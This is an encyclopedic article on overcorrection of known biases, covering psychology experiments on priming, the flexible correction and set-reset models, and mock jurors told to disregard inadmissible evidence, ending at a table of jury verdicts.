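# Overcorrection: When Humans or AI Systems Try to Offset a Known Bias

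## What a correction needs to know about a bias

Overcorrection happens when people know or suspect that a judgement is biased and adjust it too far to offset the bias. Suppose a woman meets a stranger just after a task that made her think about kindness. She will tend to find the stranger kinder than she otherwise would, an effect psychologists call priming. But if she notices that the task prompted those thoughts, she may discount her good impression so much that she rates the stranger as less kind than she would have without priming. The American psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described this reversal in a 1994 review of the research, which the economics site Econlib (2010) quotes at length. Later attempts to reproduce priming effects have often failed, so the example is better as an illustration of overcorrection than as evidence for it.

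The problem also arises outside first impressions. Judges tell jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard, polling firms change their methods after a bad election, and AI developers train language models to counter prejudices in the text they learned from. In each case, someone has to decide how much to correct, often without any measurement of the bias.

### Bias, correction and the standard behind them

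Bias here means a systematic difference between a judgement and a stated standard, such as the truth, or the judgement the same person would have made without some irrelevant piece of information. Random scatter doesn't count as bias. Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination*, similarly distinguish noise, the number of errors people make, from bias, the degree to which those errors favour one group over another. If a grader gives friends four points more than their essays deserve, subtracting four points from those marks corrects the bias. No fixed adjustment will help if the grader's marks instead vary at random by three points either way.

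A correction is a change made to a judgement, or to a system that produces judgements, in order to remove a bias. If the change is smaller than the bias, part of the original error remains, which is called undercorrection. If the change is larger than the bias, it creates an error in the opposite direction, which is called overcorrection. The error that remains after a correction is called the residual bias.

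An error in the opposite direction can also have causes other than deliberate correction. *Reactance to Transgressors*, a paper on why authorities punish more harshly when the setting leads people to expect leniency, examines evaluators who were stricter with a rule-breaker on that person's birthday. The evaluators may have feared being too lenient and overcorrected. The researchers favor a different explanation, reactance, in which evaluators push back against the expectation of leniency. Either could produce a harsh verdict, and the researchers ran a separate experiment with 101 participants to test the overcorrection explanation, alerting some of them to the possibility of bias.

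Every claim of overcorrection also assumes a standard for the unbiased answer, and changing the standard can turn an overcorrection into an undercorrection. Suppose a panel of examiners would give an essay 60. One grader, who marks everybody three points too harshly, would give it 57 if grading blind. Knowing that a friend wrote it, the grader settles on 61, then subtracts three points to be fair and records 58. The correction was one point too small if the standard is the grader's blind mark, because the bias was then four points, but two points too large if the standard is the panel's mark, because the bias was then only one. A university should use the blind mark if it wants graders to treat friends and strangers alike, and the panel's mark if it wants marks to be comparable across graders.

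Sometimes a correction can't be checked against a right answer. Khan, Dang and Mack (2014), in *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments*, count a correction as successful when people's own leanings no longer predict how they rate somebody. This standard measures agreement between judges, who can agree on a wrong answer.

### What a corrector may not know

Someone who wants to correct a judgement may know that a bias exists but not its direction, or know its direction but not its size. They can also easily overlook whether the bias affects the case at hand.

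*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm who interviews a young African-American lawyer, Mr. Jones. She finds him arrogant and less brilliant than she wants, argues against hiring him, and then wonders whether his race influenced her. She may well know that some interviewers are racially prejudiced and that such prejudice would lower her opinion of Mr. Jones. But she does not know how much it lowered her opinion, or whether it affected her at all, since Mr. Jones may simply have been arrogant. Wilson and colleagues argue that introspection is little help because people often know their final impression without knowing how it formed.

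Khan and colleagues write that people seem to sense the direction of their biases but not always the magnitude. *Reactance to Transgressors* argues that people often overcorrect because the magnitude is hard to estimate. That explanation is incomplete. If the magnitude were only hard to estimate, people should guess too low as well as too high, so something else must push their guesses upward for overcorrection to be the usual result.

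People can start correcting for a bias without having detected it. In a study that Khan and colleagues describe, Diederik Stapel, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz (1998) asked people to rate the desirability of the weather in cities of the American Midwest. The participants had first rated vacation spots, either for their weather, an obvious source of bias, or for job satisfaction, a subtle one. When the researchers said that the earlier ratings would influence the later ones, both groups adjusted. When the researchers warned that some unspecified bias might be present, only the people who had rated weather adjusted. The explicit warning thus led the people who had rated job satisfaction to make a correction, though they would probably have found nothing to correct on their own. Stapel later admitted fabricating data in other work. Khan and colleagues note that this study has not been retracted,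 but it deserves less weight than an independent result would.

Without a measurement of the bias, the direction and size of a correction have to come from a belief about it, which makes the correction theory-driven. This belief is often a naive theory of bias, an everyday idea of how, and how strongly, some factor sways people's judgement. In the flexible correction model that Petty and Wegener present in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1993), people use such beliefs to adjust away from the bias they expect, whichever direction they expect it to take.

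Blinding removes the need to guess at the bias because it keeps the biasing information from the judge, leaving nothing to correct. Stafford, Holroyd and Scaife, who have designed training on bias in decision making, call this "insulating" a decision. They distinguish it from mitigating a bias, for instance by imagining the opposite, and from removing the bias through cognitive training.

As a young professor, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman read all of one student's exam essays before moving on to the next student, and he noticed that the marks within each booklet were strikingly similar. His opinion of the first essay was influencing how he marked the rest, which psychologists call a halo effect. In a passage from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that Bertram (2012) quotes in *Evaluating students*, Kahneman describes his solution, which was a form of blinding. He marked everyone's first essay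 before anyone's second and wrote the marks where he would not see them, so he never had to work out how many points the halo effect was worth.

Blinding can also show how large a bias is. A judge's answer without the biasing information is a blinded baseline, and the difference between that baseline and the same judge's ordinary answer is the size of the bias.

### The arithmetic of a single correction

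A biased judgement equals the unbiased value plus a bias *b*. Subtracting a correction *c* leaves a residual bias of *b* − *c*. When *b* is positive, a correction greater than *b* overshoots and leaves an error of size *c* − *b*. If *c* is less than 2*b*, this error is still smaller than the original one, so the corrected judgement is closer to the right answer than before. If *c* is greater than 2*b*, the correction has made the error larger.

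Take the grader who marks friends' essays four points too high, and an essay that deserves 60. The uncorrected mark is 64.

| Points subtracted | Final mark | Residual bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | +4 | No correction |
| 2 | 62 | +2 | Undercorrection |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | On target |
| 6 | 58 | −2 | Overcorrection, closer than no correction |
| 10 | 54 | −6 | Overcorrection, worse than no correction |

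The break-even point is eight, where the correction leaves an error as large as the original bias. Subtracting two points is as accurate as subtracting six, but the errors disadvantage different people. Subtracting two leaves the friend with two unearned points over classmates, while subtracting six takes two earned points from the friend because of the friendship.

Getting the direction wrong is always harmful. Suppose the grader, out of fear of favouritism, has in fact been marking friends four points too low. Subtracting another four doubles the error. Getting the direction right guarantees only that some small enough correction will help, because anything between zero and 2*b* does. A grader who does not know *b* does not know what counts as small enough. Six points off is an improvement if the bias is four and a mistake if the bias is two. (The best correction for somebody uncertain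 about *b* is a separate problem.)

If *b* is zero, any correction creates a bias. Under a four-point rule, a friend whose essay the grader would have fairly marked at 60 receives 56. This can happen even when the grader knows the average bias exactly. Suppose the average is four points because the grader gives half of the friends eight points too many and the other half nothing extra. Subtracting four from everybody's mark brings the average bias to zero, but it leaves half of the marks four points too high and the other half four points too low. The average size of the errors is still four points, the same as before the correction.

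### When people can undo an unwanted influence

Wilson and Brekke studied the general problem of mental contamination, which they defined as unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to judgements, emotions or behaviour a person does not want. According to their 1994 review, people can undo it only if they are aware of the unwanted process, are motivated to correct for it, know the direction and size of the bias, and have enough control over their responses to adjust them. They must be aware of a bias in the particular judgement they are making, and general knowledge that prejudice exists is not enough. Without awareness or motivation, they will not begin a correction, and without control, they cannot carry one out even if they know exactly what it should be. A correction that goes too far suggests that the person misjudged the size of the bias.

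A study by Sczesny and Kühnen (2004), which Khan and colleagues also describe, bears on whether people can control a correction. Participants rated men and women on leadership competence, some while under an additional mental load. Those under load rated the men as more competent, in line with the stereotype. Those without it rated men and women alike, although nobody had told them to correct for anything. If equal ratings are the standard, the participants without the load corrected by the right amount, and the load was enough to prevent the others from doing so.

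The training in Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) treats unintentional prejudice as a habit that people can break through motivation, awareness and effort. They don't need to know the size of the bias, because breaking the habit leaves no bias to offset. They would need to know it if they kept the habit and adjusted the result instead.

A warning can make people aware of a bias, and perhaps motivate them to correct it, but they can't learn the size of the bias from a bare warning. The results Wilson and Brekke collected are about as mixed as one would then expect. In some studies warnings removed the bias, and in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all.

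*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (2018) reports an incomplete correction. Participants rated several targets after receiving information in which some items were repeated. Repetition adds no information, so an unbiased judge would score zero on the study's measure of how far it shifted the ratings. Participants who received no warning averaged +28.34. The researchers warned the others that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests, which greatly reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The average over both groups was +18.45, which implies that the warned participants scored about 9 and had corrected for roughly two thirds of the bias.

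Khan and colleagues asked 130 White American women, all undergraduates, to read a conversation in which Ann tells Jim that she is getting Bs and Cs. In one version, Jim asks whether she has thought about getting a tutor, which could seem helpful or condescending. Half of the women had first read an instruction to watch for any factor that might bias their answers and to adjust for it. The instruction did not mention gender. Among women who had not read it, those with traditional views about gender rated Jim's behaviour more favourably than those with egalitarian views did, but this pattern reversed among women who had read it. In another version, Jim suggests an easier major, which is plainly rude, and traditional and egalitarian women both rated him unfavourably.

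The reversal shows that the two groups' combined adjustments were larger than the initial gap between their ratings, but not that both groups overcorrected. For example, traditional women might have started two points above a fair rating of Jim and egalitarian women two points below it. If the traditional women then dropped five points and the egalitarian women didn't move, the order would reverse even though only the traditional women had overcorrected. The experiment has no fair rating of Jim, so it can't show which group overcorrected.

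Wilson and Brekke found a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection across different studies and different biases, which is not good evidence that people are rational. Econlib says economists would probably count such a mixture in favour of human rationality, presumably because sensible people err on both sides when they estimate something difficult. That reasoning would hold if each person's errors scattered around the correct answer for the same bias. But people who reliably correct too little for repetition and too much for priming are wrong in a predictable direction both times, and averaging the two errors doesn't help someone who faces only one of them.

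## Readers told not to be swayed by a speaker

Someone may correct too little for one bias and too much for another by following the same procedure with a different belief about each bias. The social psychologists Richard Petty and Duane Wegener built their flexible correction model on this idea. The model implies that people can correct for a bias they don't have, and readers seem to have done so in an experiment that Petty and Wegener ran with Paul White. The readers had judged a proposal almost entirely on its arguments until the researchers told them to ignore their feelings about the speaker.

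### How the flexible correction model works

Petty, Wegener and White (1998) describe four steps in correcting for bias. A person must first be willing and able to look for bias, and then find something that might be causing it. They also need a theory of the direction and size of the effect, which they may already hold or form on the spot. Finally, they must be willing and able to use that theory to adjust their judgement.

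Suppose a student reads a speech by somebody who has insulted her university, and she decides that the insult has coloured her opinion of the speech. She believes that insults make people about three points too harsh, so she adds three points to her rating without finding out how much the insult affected it. The 1998 paper therefore allows that a correction can overshoot, bias a fair judgement or make an existing bias worse. Wilson and Brekke list knowing the size of the bias among the conditions for a successful correction, but in the flexible correction model people need only a belief about its size to attempt one.

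The model also separates correcting for a bias from thinking hard. Persuasion researchers had often found that a speaker's likability matters less when readers think carefully about a message. Careful readers might notice their liking for the speaker and correct for it, but the arguments might also outweigh it, or readers might consider the speaker's charm as a reason to agree and reject it as a bad one. Careful thought doesn't always prevent such influences, either. In a 1993 study by Petty and other colleagues, a pleasant mood made people judge an advertised product more favourably whether or not they were thinking hard about the advertisement. Among those who thought hard, the mood led to more favourable thoughts about the product, which made their judgement more favourable.

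When Petty and Wegener began, psychologists usually assumed that a context pulls judgements towards itself, an effect called assimilation. Correcting would then always mean moving a judgement away from the context, and correcting too far would produce the opposite effect, contrast. Petty and Wegener tested this assumption in 1993. They first asked people how they expected a context to affect judgements of a target, and people expected assimilation for some pairings and contrast for others. They then chose a context that people expected to produce contrast. Participants given no instruction did show contrast, and those told to correct moved their judgements towards the context. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that people had only changed how they used the words on the rating scale, and another produced the same corrections with subtler prompts.

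Vaughn and Weary (2003) describe one such context in *Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments*. People tend to believe that thinking about the weather in tropical resorts makes the weather in the American Midwest seem less desirable. When the researchers told participants to correct for the resorts' influence, they raised their ratings of the Midwest, although nobody had told them the direction of the bias.

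Wegener and Petty followed this up in 1995 and found that people in the same context corrected in opposite directions when they held opposite theories. The theories often predicted the size of the corrections too. In an unpublished study that Petty, Wegener and White summarise, participants first said how they thought noise affects an audience, in what looked like a separate study. They then all heard the same recording of a persuasive message through static. The more strongly they believed that noise turns listeners against a message, the more favourably they rated this one. Everyone was instructed to correct, so there was no uncorrected group for comparison.

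### Praise, insults and a proposal for exams

In the first of the 1998 experiments, 120 undergraduates at Ohio State University each read a one-page interview with a college official who had previously worked at the University of Michigan, Ohio State's rival. In one version he praised Ohio State's students as more engaged than Michigan's, and in the other he called them less mature. The students then had four minutes to read his speech, which proposed requiring seniors to pass comprehensive exams before graduating. Half read four strong arguments, for example that starting salaries had risen by over $4,000 at universities with such exams. The others read four weak ones, for example that exams motivate students by making them more anxious.

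All the students rated the speaker, which kept him in mind. Just before giving their opinion of the exams, half of them also read a warning that information unrelated to the speech might influence them. The warning, which the researchers repeated aloud, included a request not to let "non-speech factors, such as your personal opinion about the speaker" affect their ratings. It identified a possible source of bias, but each student had to judge the bias's direction and size.

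The researchers measured opinions of the exams on five scales, which they standardised and averaged, so that zero is roughly the average student's opinion.

| Speaker | No instruction | Instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likable | .18 | −.07 | −.25 |
| Dislikable | −.35 | .23 | +.58 |
| Likable minus dislikable | .53 | −.30 | −.83 |

Without the instruction, students were more favourable to the exams when the likable speaker proposed them. With the instruction, they were slightly more favourable when the dislikable speaker did. The instruction shifted the difference by about one and a half times its original size. If the right difference is zero, the students overcorrected, but the difference was still smaller than before.

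However, the reversal is too small to rely on. The published test results imply a standard error of roughly .22 for the final gap of .30, and researchers usually treat a gap as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Petty, Wegener and White say the speaker's influence disappeared and describe the reversal as slight. A correction of the right size would fit these numbers about as well as an overcorrection.

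Most of the movement came from students who had read the dislikable speaker. Their rise of .58 was statistically significant, but the fall of .25 for the likable speaker was not. Every student had read the interview, so the experiment had no blinded baseline and can't show whether the praise had made students too favourable, the insult had made them too harsh, or both. If the insult caused the whole gap, the students who moved had a bias to correct, but if the praise caused it, their opinion was already fair. The researchers suggest that students may have thought the praise had little effect on them, since many disliked the proposal anyway, or that they were keener to be fair to a man they disliked.

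The instruction did not make students weigh the arguments more closely. Opinions averaged .29 after strong arguments and −.29 after weak ones, and the instruction barely changed this difference. This supports the model's distinction between correcting for a bias and thinking hard, at least when the instruction comes after the speech, as it did here.

### Correcting for an influence that was hardly there

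In the second experiment, 56 students all read the strong arguments. To make half of them read carefully, the researchers told them that the university might introduce the exams the following year and gave them only one digit to remember. The others read that the exams were ten years away and had to memorise a seven-digit number, which gave them less reason to read carefully and made it harder to do so. As before, half of each group received the instruction, which asked them not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them and to "judge the issue on its merits only". Opinions could range from −16 to +16.

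Without the instruction, the likable speaker's proposal scored 12.14 among casual readers and the dislikable speaker's scored 6.00. Among careful readers the scores were 9.00 and 8.43, so the speaker made almost no difference. The instruction changed careful readers' opinions too, which suggests they had not already been correcting for the speaker, and the researchers found no sign that it worked differently in the two groups. Averaged over both groups, opinion of the dislikable speaker's proposal rose from 7.21 to 11.64, while opinion of the likable speaker's fell from 10.57 to 9.29, a drop that could be due to chance. This removed the gap for casual readers. Careful readers, who had hardly any gap to begin with, ended up favouring the proposal when it came from the dislikable speaker.

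The flexible correction model predicts this result if both groups held the same belief about how much a speaker sways people, because a correction that was about right for casual readers would be too large for careful ones. The students' own reports are also consistent with this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 11, students who received the instruction rated their effort to ignore the speaker at 8.2, against 6.9 for the rest, and careful readers reported no more effort than casual ones.

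But neither experiment asked students how strongly they thought the speaker had influenced them, so the researchers had to infer those beliefs from the corrections they were supposed to explain. The speaker might have had only a modest effect on careful readers, or the students might have taken the instruction as a hint that the researchers wanted them to be fair to the dislikable man.

The experiment is also very small, with an average of seven students in each of its eight conditions. The paper shows the careful readers' opinions after the instruction only in a graph and reports no separate test of their reversal. Averaged across careful and casual readers, students who received the instruction favoured the dislikable speaker by 2.35 points. If the casual readers favoured neither speaker, the careful readers must have favoured the dislikable one by about 4.7 points. The published tests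 imply a standard error of about 2.3 for a difference between two groups of seven, so the reversal is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The claim that careful readers had nothing to correct is also uncertain. Their initial gap was 0.57, but the true gap could have been four or five points in the likable speaker's favour. The evidence that the speaker swayed careful readers less than casual ones was also only marginal (p < .09).

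The experiment also cannot establish that the two groups corrected by similar amounts. The three-way interaction, which tests whether the instruction's effect on the speaker gap depended on how carefully people read, was far from significant (p > .6). But with so few students, this test would usually miss a difference as large as the average correction, 5.7 points.

About midway through the planned experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team for the second year in a row. Because the speaker in the experiment had come from Michigan, the researchers excluded the later sessions from the main results and analysed them separately. They had a good reason and reported both sets of results, but they could only have made this decision after the experiment had begun. In the later sessions, the instruction had no effect. Students rated their effort to ignore the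 speaker at 5.1 if they had received the instruction and 4.8 if they had not. The speaker's likability now seemed to matter more to careful readers than to casual ones, though again only marginally.

Petty, Wegener and White suspect that these students disliked the speaker so much that they argued against him as they read, and perhaps felt justified in doing so. This fits the model, since people won't correct for a feeling they see no reason to remove, but the explanation was proposed after seeing the results. Taken at face value, the two sets of sessions suggest that an instruction to be fair helps people correct for mild dislike but not for strong dislike, where a correction would matter more.

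### What later experiments found

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 1998 experiments. The corrections in Vaughn and Weary are a useful comparison because their first study had the blinded baseline that the 1998 experiments lacked. Vaughn and Weary worked at Ohio State and thanked Wegener for his comments, so their work is not fully independent.

In a pilot study, people predicted how being in their dream vacation spot would affect their opinion of an ordinary place. Their average answer was −2.34 on a scale from −4 (much less pleasant) to +4. In the main study, 195 other students thought about the Bahamas, Hawaii and Jamaica before rating the weather in Indianapolis, Kansas City and Des Moines. Some first read a mild warning asking them to adjust if they felt that something was having an unwanted influence on their ratings. Another 49 students rated the three cities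 without thinking about the islands, and gave them an average of 4.86 out of 9.

Vaughn and Weary had measured students' causal uncertainty, a lasting doubt about one's ability to understand why things happen. Students who scored high corrected their ratings after the warning without overcorrecting, while low scorers showed no significant correction. The warning came from *The smell of bias*, the study of Midwestern weather by Stapel, Martin and Schwarz. Like them, Vaughn and Weary also tried to vary how obvious the source of the bias was. They had students either read or rate the names of the islands, but this made no significant difference.

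Their second study, with 73 students, produced undercorrection. The students wrote ten words beginning with *r* and ten with *r* as the third letter, then estimated which kind is more common in English. Words beginning with *r* come to mind more easily, so people wrongly think they are more common. Again, the students who corrected after a warning were those high in causal uncertainty, but even the most uncertain did not correct enough.

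The students may have had a roughly accurate theory about islands and too weak a theory about words, as a defender of the flexible correction model could argue, but the model could explain any result in this way. Vaughn and Weary measured how strong people thought each effect was, but on a different scale from the judgements, so a belief of −2.34 does not translate into a number of points on the weather scale. To predict an overcorrection, a researcher would have to ask people beforehand how many points they think the influence shifts their judgements, and then measure the actual shift. Researchers often skip even the first step. Baker (2019), in *The log in my eye*, a thesis on political bias, notes that studies have rarely measured directly how much political bias people expect, even though such beliefs are important to correction.

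*An overcorrection framing effect* (Seta, Seta and McCormick, 2020) reports more recent evidence of overshooting. People usually judge a product more favourably when a label calls it 99% pure than when it says 1% impure. The two labels mean the same thing, so an unbiased judge would rate the product equally under either, which gives these experiments a clearer standard than the 1998 ones had. In all three experiments, Seta and colleagues found the usual effect when they left people alone. They reversed it in two of the experiments by prompting people to consider the complementary information, such as the 1% that is impure when the label says 99% pure, and in the third by describing the source of the label as untrustworthy.

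The third experiment is the closest to the speech studies because people had a reason to distrust whoever was addressing them. The other two are harder to classify. People who think about the impure 1% because a researcher mentioned it may judge the product differently without deliberately correcting for anything. Seta and colleagues explain the reversals by priming, and they also discuss the possibility that people average the two descriptions. As with the women who rated Jim's advice to Ann, a reversal does not show which group went too far.

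### Removing part of one's own opinion

The flexible correction model attributes overcorrection to people overestimating the bias. Leonard Martin had proposed a different cause a decade earlier in his set-reset model, which goes back to his 1983 dissertation, *Categorization and Differentiation*. In Martin's account, thoughts and feelings from the context first blend with a person's reaction to the thing they are judging. People who notice this try to remove what came from the context, but they can't cleanly separate the two, so they also remove some of their own reaction. Their judgement then ends up too far from the context.

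Suppose a reader would be two points in favour of the exams if she knew nothing about the speaker, and his praise for her university adds another two. She feels four points of approval but can't tell how much of it comes from the praise. If she attributes three points to the praise, she discards a point of her real opinion and ends up only one point in favour. She overcorrects because she has misidentified the source of a feeling, which can happen without any prior belief about how strongly praise affects people.

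Bless and Schwarz (2010) describe a similar error in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*. They cite a finding by Martin and others that people exclude a thought from a judgement when they believe something irrelevant brought it to mind, even if the thought is relevant. The judgement moves further when people exclude more of these thoughts or more extreme ones.

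This account can also explain the careful readers in the 1998 experiment. A student with real doubts about the exams might have attributed some of them to her dislike of the speaker and discarded them, even if the dislike had not affected her opinion. She would then have become too favourable without holding any theory about the size of his influence. The account fits less well with the relative sizes of the shifts in opinion. All the students read strong arguments and, on average, supported the exams, so readers of the likable speaker should have had plenty of genuine approval to mistake for the effect of his charm, and should have made a large correction. But opinions shifted more for the dislikable speaker's proposal. The estimates of the shifts are too imprecise for this difference to be much evidence against the account.

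The better argument against the set-reset model comes from the Midwestern weather example. Thinking about Hawaii makes Des Moines seem worse, and people who correct for this raise their rating of Des Moines. It is hard to see what they could be subtracting, since their opinion of Des Moines contains no misplaced enthusiasm about Hawaii. Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *The Flexible Correction Model*, point out that psychologists designed subtraction theories for assimilation, the usual result in early priming experiments, while a correction based on a person's theory of the bias can go in either direction. In a later review, *Setting aside mood-biased thoughts and judgements*, Chien, Hsiao and colleagues (2019) add that people can correct for anything they believe is biasing them, even if it does not fit easily into accounts of how thoughts about a target combine. Wegener and Petty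 co-wrote both reviews, so neither is neutral. A defender of subtraction could also reply that people remove the disappointment Hawaii caused, which would raise the rating of Des Moines too.

With that reply, subtraction could correct in both directions, but the two models would still disagree about when people go too far. Suppose a second reader is two points against the exams and has read the same praise. Her objections don't feel like the result of a compliment, so Martin's account predicts that she will find it easier to remove only the speaker's influence and will overshoot less than the reader who already supported the exams. The flexible correction model predicts that both readers will subtract three points if both believe the praise added three.

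An experiment could separate these predictions by asking readers, some weeks beforehand, how many points they think a likable or dislikable speaker shifts a rating. Some would then read arguments they find convincing, others would read arguments they find poor, and a further group would read each speech with no information about the speaker. If the size of the correction depended on readers' earlier estimates and not on their opinion of the arguments, that would favour Petty and Wegener. Martin's account would gain support if, whatever their estimates, people overshot mainly when their own opinion and their feelings about the speaker were both favourable or both unfavourable. Both processes might be at work, in which case a reader with a perfectly accurate estimate of the speaker's effect could still overcorrect. Adding mental load, a common method in this research, would not help much to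 separate the accounts, because correction takes effort under both.

The experiment should also include an unrelated proposal by somebody else. Bless and Schwarz argue that when people exclude information from their picture of something, that information can become part of the standard they judge it by. A disliked speaker might lower that standard, making his proposal look better by comparison even if readers make no adjustment for bias. If so, the unrelated proposal should look better too, whereas if readers subtract their feelings about the speaker, only their opinion of his own proposal should change.

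## Mock jurors told to disregard evidence

American jurors sometimes hear evidence that the judge then rules inadmissible and tells them to disregard. They must reach the verdict they would have reached without it. Their task is similar to the one given to the students who had to ignore a speaker's insults, but here researchers can get a blinded baseline by giving other people the same trial without the disputed evidence.

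Lawyers can argue about admissibility before a trial begins, so that jurors never hear what the judge excludes. But a witness may still mention inadmissible evidence. The opposing lawyer can then object, ask the judge to strike the testimony from the record, ask for an instruction to disregard it, or ask for a mistrial (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*). Mistrials are expensive and judges rarely declare them, so the instruction is the usual remedy.

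Courts presume that jurors obey instructions about how to use evidence, but many judges don't believe it. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) collects their doubts. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson called the idea that jurors obey "unmitigated fiction". The appeals judge Learned Hand thought that instructions to use evidence for one purpose but not another demanded "a mental gymnastic" that nobody could perform. Sklansky finds this too pessimistic and argues that the instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others.

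Some courts worry that an instruction to disregard evidence makes matters worse. At John Antonio Poole's trial in Michigan, the jury heard a hearsay statement by his uncle that implicated him. His lawyer did not object, and Poole argued on appeal that this was ineffective assistance. The appeals court disagreed, because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

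### How much of the evidence usually remains

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to disregard it did not eliminate the effect, so on average jurors undercorrected.

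The average juror can end up too confident of guilt even when some jurors overcorrect. If seventy jurors in a hundred end up ten points too confident and the other thirty end up five points too doubtful, the average is still 5.5 points too high. The review is good evidence that overcorrection is not the usual result, but some jurors might still overcorrect after certain rulings.

Steblay and colleagues also found that jurors give evidence more weight when a lawyer objects to it and the judge admits it, which makes a correction harder to measure. Suppose jurors put the chance of guilt at 50% without a recording and at 65% with it when nobody objects. If the judge overrules an objection, they say 75%, and if the judge tells them to disregard the recording, they say 55%. Compared with the 75%, the instruction seems to remove 20 points, more than the 15 the recording added without an objection.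 But five points of bias remain compared with jurors who never heard the recording, which is the comparison that matters for the defendant.

Instructions to disregard evidence can also backfire. Sandberg and colleagues describe the University of Chicago's jury project of the 1950s, in which some mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance. Jurors who were told by the judge to disregard the insurance awarded higher damages than those who heard about it without any objection.

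Psychologists have two popular explanations for such failures, though neither explains why a juror would correct too far. According to the theory of ironic processes, people who try to suppress a thought become more sensitive to it when their minds are busy, as jurors' minds are when following a complicated trial. The other is reactance, in which jurors resent the restriction and pay more attention to the forbidden evidence, especially after a strong warning.

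### Illegal evidence and unreliable evidence

Jurors may also understand an instruction, be able to follow it, and choose not to. Suppose the police record a man admitting to a murder on a wiretap they had no warrant for, and the judge excludes the recording after the jury has heard it. A juror still has good reason to think that the man did it, and may feel that acquitting him would be unjust. If she relies on the recording, her verdict is biased under the court's standard, but it may well be closer to the truth than the verdict of a juror who obeys.

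In a 1997 study, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers told some mock jurors that a wiretap was inadmissible because the police had obtained it illegally, and others that it was inadmissible because it was unreliable. According to Sandberg and colleagues, guilty verdicts were more common among jurors who were told it was illegal. The jurors seem to have corrected more readily for evidence they had reason to doubt.

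In *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony* (2001), Sommers and Kassin then asked which jurors make this distinction. Mock jurors read a trial summary that contained either no wiretap, as a control, or an incriminating one. The wiretap was admissible, inadmissible because it was unreliable, or inadmissible because it violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Sommers and Kassin also compared jurors who were high and low in need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking.

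Jurors high in need for cognition disregarded the wiretap when it was unreliable but not when it violated due process. Other jurors did not show this pattern. Those high in need for cognition also overcorrected: they estimated a lower probability of guilt when the wiretap was unreliable than in the control version, where there was no wiretap to disregard.

The same kind of juror overcorrected for the unreliable wiretap and undercorrected for the illegal one. This suggests that these jurors first asked whether the evidence deserved to influence them, and tried to remove its influence only when they decided it did not. A general habit of trying too hard to be fair would have led them to overcorrect in both cases.

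*Overcorrection* (2004), a law review article, describes a similar reversal outside the courtroom. People in a study compared two job candidates who each had two positive letters of recommendation. The second also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. People rated the second candidate higher, although the valid information about the two was the same. The article concludes that people systematically overcorrect when they take in information and later have to disregard it. That is too strong a claim about jurors, given what Steblay and colleagues found. Much of the difference could be because jurors often have a reason to keep using excluded evidence, while people in the study had no reason to keep using the irrelevant letter.

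*Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* discusses two studies of this question. It also mentions jurors who try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they favour the defendant, and warns that an order to disregard evidence can reinforce the evidence's effect.

### What a judge should say

*Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the flexible correction model to the courtroom, where jurors' naive theories of bias would guide their corrections. If a judge says only "disregard the recording", jurors have to decide whether its influence is unwanted, in which direction it sways them and by how much. If the judge adds that the recording is unreliable, they have a reason to correct for it but still don't know by how much. The model implies that a good explanation will lead more jurors to adjust their judgments without making those adjustments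 more accurate. This is an improvement as long as most jurors are correcting too little, but it can lead others to overcorrect.

The effect of a sterner warning is harder to predict. Jurors might infer that the recording strongly influences them and correct for it more, or they might resent the warning and correct less.

The evidence on how judges should word these instructions is mixed. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply more when the judge gives a rationale for the ruling. *Jurors Are Only Human*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields that draws on work by Shari Diamond and Neil Vidmar, recommends telling jurors why they must not consider something rather than just admonishing them or saying nothing. But in an Arizona State University thesis, McCowan tried new instructions based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on a few basic concerns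 such as fairness and loyalty. In most cases, these instructions did not help jurors disregard prejudicial evidence.

Mock jurors in one of the studies by Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997) seem to have come closest to the right amount of correction. A defence lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. The jurors then convicted at a rate similar to that of jurors who had never heard the testimony. Judges can't use this method because they have to appear impartial.

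Sandberg and colleagues combined several of these ideas. Their mock jurors read about a man who had shot somebody in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old criminal conviction. The first study, with 322 participants, tested four additions to the judge's instruction: the defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction, the judge explained that it was too old to be very relevant, jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, and jurors advised future jurors on how to do so. Only the combination of all four had a statistically significant effect.

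Considered separately, the judge's explanation was associated with slightly fewer acquittals, though this could easily be chance (p = .19). It also gave jurors a weaker reason to disregard the evidence than the explanation in the wiretap studies did. A juror who learns that a recording is unreliable may doubt what it contains, but the judge's explanation gave no reason to doubt that the old conviction was real.

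In the second study, 624 new participants read the same case in one of four versions.

| What jurors read | Number of jurors | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conviction | 161 | 43.5% |
| Earlier conviction, no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| Earlier conviction and instruction | 155 | 46.5% |
| Earlier conviction, instruction and all four additions | 156 | 37.2% |

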